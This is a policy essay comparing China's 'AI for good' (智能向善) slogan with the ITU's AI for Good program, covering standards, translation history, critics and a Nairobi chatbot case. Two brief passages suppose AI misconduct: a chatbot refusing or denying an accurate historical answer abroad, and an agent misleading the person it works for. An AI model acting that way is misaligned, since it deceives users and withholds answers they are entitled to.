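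Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, made a similar argument in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Party journal. He wrote that AI has no independent consciousness, value judgment or moral responsibility, and that its proper place is as a new tool of production. Yet in the same essay he describes industrial machines as evolving from passive tools into "actively collaborating agents" that perceive and decide. These views are compatible because an agent in the engineering sense need not be a moral one. But requiring only the users to be good becomes less helpful as machines make more of the decisions.

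Zeng Yi, a member of the committee behind the 2021 Ethical Norms, emphasizes the technology more. "AI has never been neutral," he told Global Times, and without an ethical safety framework it "lacks boundaries". *China contributes to improving global AI governance* (Liu, 2023) reports that he also linked human wellbeing to the technical requirement that AI be robust and safe. Engineers can test for robustness and safety, but a robust system can still serve a bad purpose.

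Liu Wei and Yang are right that responsibility stays with people, but an AI system's own tendencies can still matter. A guide dog has no moral responsibility either, yet its owner depends on its temperament every day.

### An illustration: a question from Nairobi

The three readings lead to different results in an ordinary case. Suppose a student in Nairobi asks a Chinese-built chatbot a question that people do ask: how many people died when the army cleared protesters from central Beijing in June 1989?

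A truthful answer would be that there is no agreed death toll. Chinese officials said soon afterwards that about 300 people had died, including soldiers, and other estimates range from several hundred into the thousands. Truthfulness requires giving this answer, and Kenyan law permits it but doesn't require it. Chinese content rules discourage or forbid it because officials treat the subject as a threat to stability and the national image.

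Those rules should not affect answers in Nairobi. The 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China. Under the Initiative, suppliers should obey the laws of the country that receives the AI, and the World Internet Conference report repeats this. But if a company trains one model for every market, the model may refuse the same questions abroad, even though no one decided that a Kenyan student should not have the answer.

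"AI for good" does not settle what the chatbot should do. If the phrase binds only states and users, it is irrelevant here because the student is not misusing anything. If it binds companies as the domestic rules do, the chatbot should probably refuse. If it describes the system's values, the official list of common values includes justice, democracy and freedom, which seem to favor an honest answer, though Chinese officials would not interpret those words as the student might. Outright denial is hard to defend on any reading, because even the 2023 measures prohibit false information and call for accuracy.

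Defenders of the Chinese approach can fairly reply that every country restricts some speech and that companies elsewhere also train models to refuse requests. But in this example, one country's restrictions apply to a user who lives under another country's law, which is hard to reconcile with China's own principle of respect for sovereignty.

### Who decides what is good?

The Nairobi case raises the most common objection to the phrase, which is that nobody has defined "good" or said who decides what qualifies. A company could call almost any product 向善, and a government could say the same of almost any restriction.

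The usual reply is that a principle for the whole world has to be broad. More than 140 countries would not have sponsored a UN resolution that defined "good". The details, on this view, belong in technical standards, which experts can revise as AI changes. Chinese officials planned to work this way from the start. Two weeks after China published the Initiative, Gao Lin, a director at the CAC, proposed using it as a guiding framework for standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization.

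Much of this has since happened, and engineers now have documents they can work with. The first safety framework came out in September 2024, and Sheehan and Singer report that a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out followed within four months. Standards for labeling AI-generated content are already in effect. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 added five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". Ten days after its release, the committee began recruiting organizations to write a grading standard. SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, covers training data, models and safety measures, and has an appendix on how to test them.

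Companies may not follow all of these requirements. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgetown University translation of the standard, says it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies.

The reply works well only where people already agree about the aim. Nearly everyone wants to know whether a video is synthetic, for example, so a committee just has to decide how to mark it. But no test can show whether a true answer about 1989 is good, so someone has to decide that before testing starts, and in China the Party and its regulators do. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, ahead of privacy, discrimination and jobs.

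Outside China there is no such judge. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its partners concede that the world agrees on general principles for AI but has "significant differences in refining concepts". In September 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran a dialogue between two commentators under the headline *用善治引领"智能向善"*, "Use good governance to lead 'AI for good'". The headline uses 善, the character for "good", to describe both governance and AI.

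## How does it differ from the ITU's "AI for Good"?

Many English readers will have seen "AI for good" used by the ITU before they saw it in a Chinese document. The agency announced its AI for Good Global Summit in March 2017, two years before a Tencent executive used the phrase in Dubai and more than four years before Chinese diplomats adopted it. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, co-organized the summit, and the first UN partners included the human rights office, UNESCO and UNICEF. According to ITU (2017), the summit was meant to speed up the "development and democratization" of AI solutions to problems such as poverty, hunger and environmental damage.

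Zhao Houlin, the Chinese engineer who led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, signed the Chinese-language invitation that April. He promised special attention to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members had adopted in 2015, ranging from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. The draft program had working groups on hunger, disasters, privacy and the ethics of AI, and a session on how to measure success. Attendance was free. Zhao also invited sponsors, telling them the event was an excellent chance to become AI leaders on the world's policy stage.

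The Goals gave the program a working definition of "good". The ITU said the program's purpose was to find practical uses of AI that advance the Goals and to spread those uses worldwide. The mission in the ITU's *About us*, "to unlock AI's potential to serve humanity", is looser and doesn't mention the Goals.

Much of AI for Good's work is introducing people who have a problem to people who may have an AI tool for it, through the summit and an online matching service. The service has more than 55,000 members, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The ITU also runs a contest for start-ups, a robotics competition for young people and AI courses, and it is working with the UN's food agency on an open-source advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. Its engineers and member companies also write technical standards on subjects such as image coding, network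 management and the environmental impact of AI. More than 470 AI standards and related publications are finished or in progress.

The most recent summit took place in Geneva from July 7 to 10, 2026, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but this includes a second forum held the same week. Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, put attendance at about 4,000 and described the summit as mainly a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off their latest applications, robots and cars. A new AI for Good Global Commission also met for the first time, with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, as co-chairs.

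### The Chinese name changed in 2024

For years, Chinese readers could easily tell the ITU's program from the slogan because the ITU's translators did not use 向善 in the program's name.

| Date | ITU text | Chinese name | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Invitation to the first summit | 人工智能造福人类 | AI benefits humanity |
| March 2018 | Circular to members | 人工智能惠及人类 | AI's benefits reach humanity |
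| May 2024 | Report to the ITU's council | 人工智能惠及人类 | AI's benefits reach humanity |
| October 2024 | Resolution on AI standards | 人工智能向善 | AI toward the good |
| March 2026 | Report to the ITU's council | 人工智能向善 | AI toward the good |

The two older names, which appear in the invitation and in Zhao's circular of March 2018, describe a benefit that people receive. The new name describes movement toward the good, and it differs from 智能向善 only in adding the word for "artificial". The translators switched between May 2024, the date of ITU's *有关全权代表大会第214号决议（2022年，布加勒斯特）（人工智能技术和电信/信息通信技术）的报告* (2024), and October, when the ITU's members adopted ITU's *第101号决议* (2024). The 2025 edition of the council report still used the old wording for the youth robotics contest, "robots' benefits reach humanity". By 2026, the Chinese edition used the "toward the good" wording for both robots and quantum technology.

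Until 2024, the two phrases were the same in English but different in Chinese, and they are now almost the same in both languages. Chinese diplomacy may have contributed to the change, since the UN adopted China's resolution on capacity building during those months and the October resolution cites it. A more mundane explanation is that 向善 had become the usual Chinese for this sense of "for good", as it already was at technology conferences in 2019 and 2020. Zhao probably wasn't responsible, because the older names date from his time in office and the new one appeared under his American successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

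### Good uses and a good direction

The ITU and the Chinese government apply "good" to different things. The ITU mostly applies it to particular uses of AI, such as the service for farmers in Lesotho. Someone could visit those farmers and ask whether their harvests had improved. In the Initiative, China asks that AI as a whole always develop in a way that benefits civilization. This goal is broader, because AI's overall direction could be disastrous even if a thousand projects were useful, but it is also much harder to check.

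The ITU's approach is easier to check than China's slogan, but that only helps if someone does check. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists demonstrations including a cheap robot that teaches children to wash their hands and vehicles that deliver aid in places too dangerous for drivers. It also lists a robot cellist and "the first robot making raclette", which has no obvious connection to the Sustainable Development Goals.

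The two also differ, at least on paper, in who judges what is good. The ITU's standard is the Goals, which UN members, including China, negotiated together. In practice, ITU staff and partners choose what appears on stage, and in 2024 the program still got most of its money from industry sponsors. The closest thing to a standard for China's phrase is the official list of humanity's common values, which China drew up and the Party interprets at home. That list includes democracy, which none of the 17 Goals mentions by name, so China's wording is more demanding in that respect.

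The Initiative has a clause on sovereignty, whereas ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which directs the agency's officials to support the program, mentions neither sovereignty nor human rights. The omission of sovereignty matters little, since a UN agency works with the consent of its member states anyway. The ITU addresses human rights mainly through its partners. The UN human rights office helped to start the summit, and in January 2026 the ITU, UNICEF and the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child issued a joint statement on children's rights and AI with more than 60 partners. A project can still be praised in Geneva without anyone asking how the government that uses it treats its critics. The Initiative has the same weakness and also does not use the term "human rights", though it calls for privacy and non-discrimination.

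The two differ most on weapons. The Initiative covers military AI as well as misuse by terrorists and criminals. The ITU treats misuse as a technical problem. For example, it works on standards for detecting deepfakes and for protecting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from attack. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2018* shows that the UN's disarmament office and its disarmament research institute were partners in the second summit, but the program's stated purpose does not extend to military AI. The Chinese phrase covers more of what matters on this point, because a government that wants AI as a whole to move toward the good cannot leave weapons to others, as an organizer of good projects reasonably can.

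Until recently the ITU program had little to do with how an AI system should behave. In July 2026 the agency announced a group on AI agents that will develop frameworks for digital identity and ensure that agents' behavior "remains trustworthy and accountable throughout their lifecycle". With a reliable identity system, a bank could check whose agent was asking for a transfer. A week later, in Shanghai, Xi called for people to shape the values of AI. That is a different demand, because an agent with a verified identity can still mislead the person it works for. But the ITU's work is setting standards, and it is much easier to write a standard for identity than for honesty.

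### Shared aims, people and words

The ITU and China agree most closely on development. *AI for good, co-creating the future* (Chen, 2026) puts capacity building at the center of China's efforts. Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, runs an AI governance center there. The center is a founding member of a UN-backed AI training network that opened in Geneva just before the summit. The ITU is planning AI clubs for schoolchildren in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. A Kenyan teenager could attend one of these clubs, later take one of the course places that Xi has promised to developing countries, and might not notice a difference in philosophy between the two. The sponsors are different, however, as the ITU's partners for the clubs are Google's charitable arm and a foundation started by the musician will.i.am.

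Some of the same people work on both sides. Zhao gave a keynote speech at a governance forum in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day of Xi's speech, and co-chairs the international advisory board of Chen's center, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). The ITU officer who handles relations with China for the Geneva summit used to be a deputy director at CAICT, the Chinese government institute behind the industry's safety commitments. The ITU's 2026 speaker list included Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. But it also included executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, and both the United States and China had pavilions, so the overlap does not show that Beijing runs the program.

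The vocabulary is not especially Chinese either. In November 2023, two weeks after China published the Initiative, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration calls for AI to be safe, "human-centric", trustworthy and responsible, "for the good of all". UN translators use 以人为本 for "human-centric", so a text prepared by the British government contained both halves of the slogan, or something close to them.

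The Bletchley wording also more clearly covers how people design, develop, deploy and use AI, so it can't be read to mean that only users have to be good. The declaration mentions the danger that AI systems might not be aligned with human intent. By joining, China accepted a broader account of "human-centric" AI than the one it had just given under its own phrase, which treated human control as a separate matter.

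### What critics say about "AI for good"

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made the best-known argument against the label in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019). He argued that computer scientists who work "for social good" rarely explain what they mean by good and tend to assume that people will know it when they see it. That hides political disagreement. Software that predicts where crimes will happen may look good to a police chief and bad to residents who are already stopped every week. Green also objected that the field has no theory of how a tool leads to lasting change. A small improvement can even strengthen an institution that needed deeper reform. Jared Moore proposed the humbler aim named in the title of *AI for Not Bad* (2019).

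*A definition, benchmark and database of AI for social good initiatives* (Cowls et al., 2021) proposes the Sustainable Development Goals as a benchmark. This helps with Green's first objection, because "reduces deaths in childbirth" is a test that a project can fail. It does less to answer the second. The ITU reports its growth largely in participants, members and standards, which don't measure whether anyone is healthier or less poor.

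Both objections apply to 智能向善. The first is stronger here because the phrase has no numerical targets like those of the Goals. The second applies to the AI courses that China has promised. They will teach people, but the benefit depends on whether graduates find computers, data and jobs at home.

A dispute at the 2025 summit was about who controls the discussion. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, was due to give a keynote criticizing "AI for social good". She said the organizers told her shortly beforehand to remove references to Israel and Palestine and to replace "genocide" with "war crimes". She gave an edited version and later published her account. An ITU spokesperson replied that speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society.

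The organizers may have had an ordinary diplomatic motive, since a UN agency answers to governments that disagree bitterly about Gaza. But Birhane's complaint was partly about the military use of AI, and the organizers of a program that promotes good uses should be able to hear that some of the companies involved also supply bad ones. The ITU's website now quotes a milder challenge from Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who represents songwriters and composers. "Good for whom?" he asked at the summit, and answered that creators should consent to the use of their work and share in what it earns.

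The same problem is more serious at Chinese events. Birhane could publish her objections, and reporters could put them to the ITU. A speaker in Shanghai who wanted to discuss the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang would probably not be allowed to speak, and Chinese media could not report the exclusion. People who use 智能向善 as a standard for AI are therefore less likely to hear when the AI around them falls short of it.
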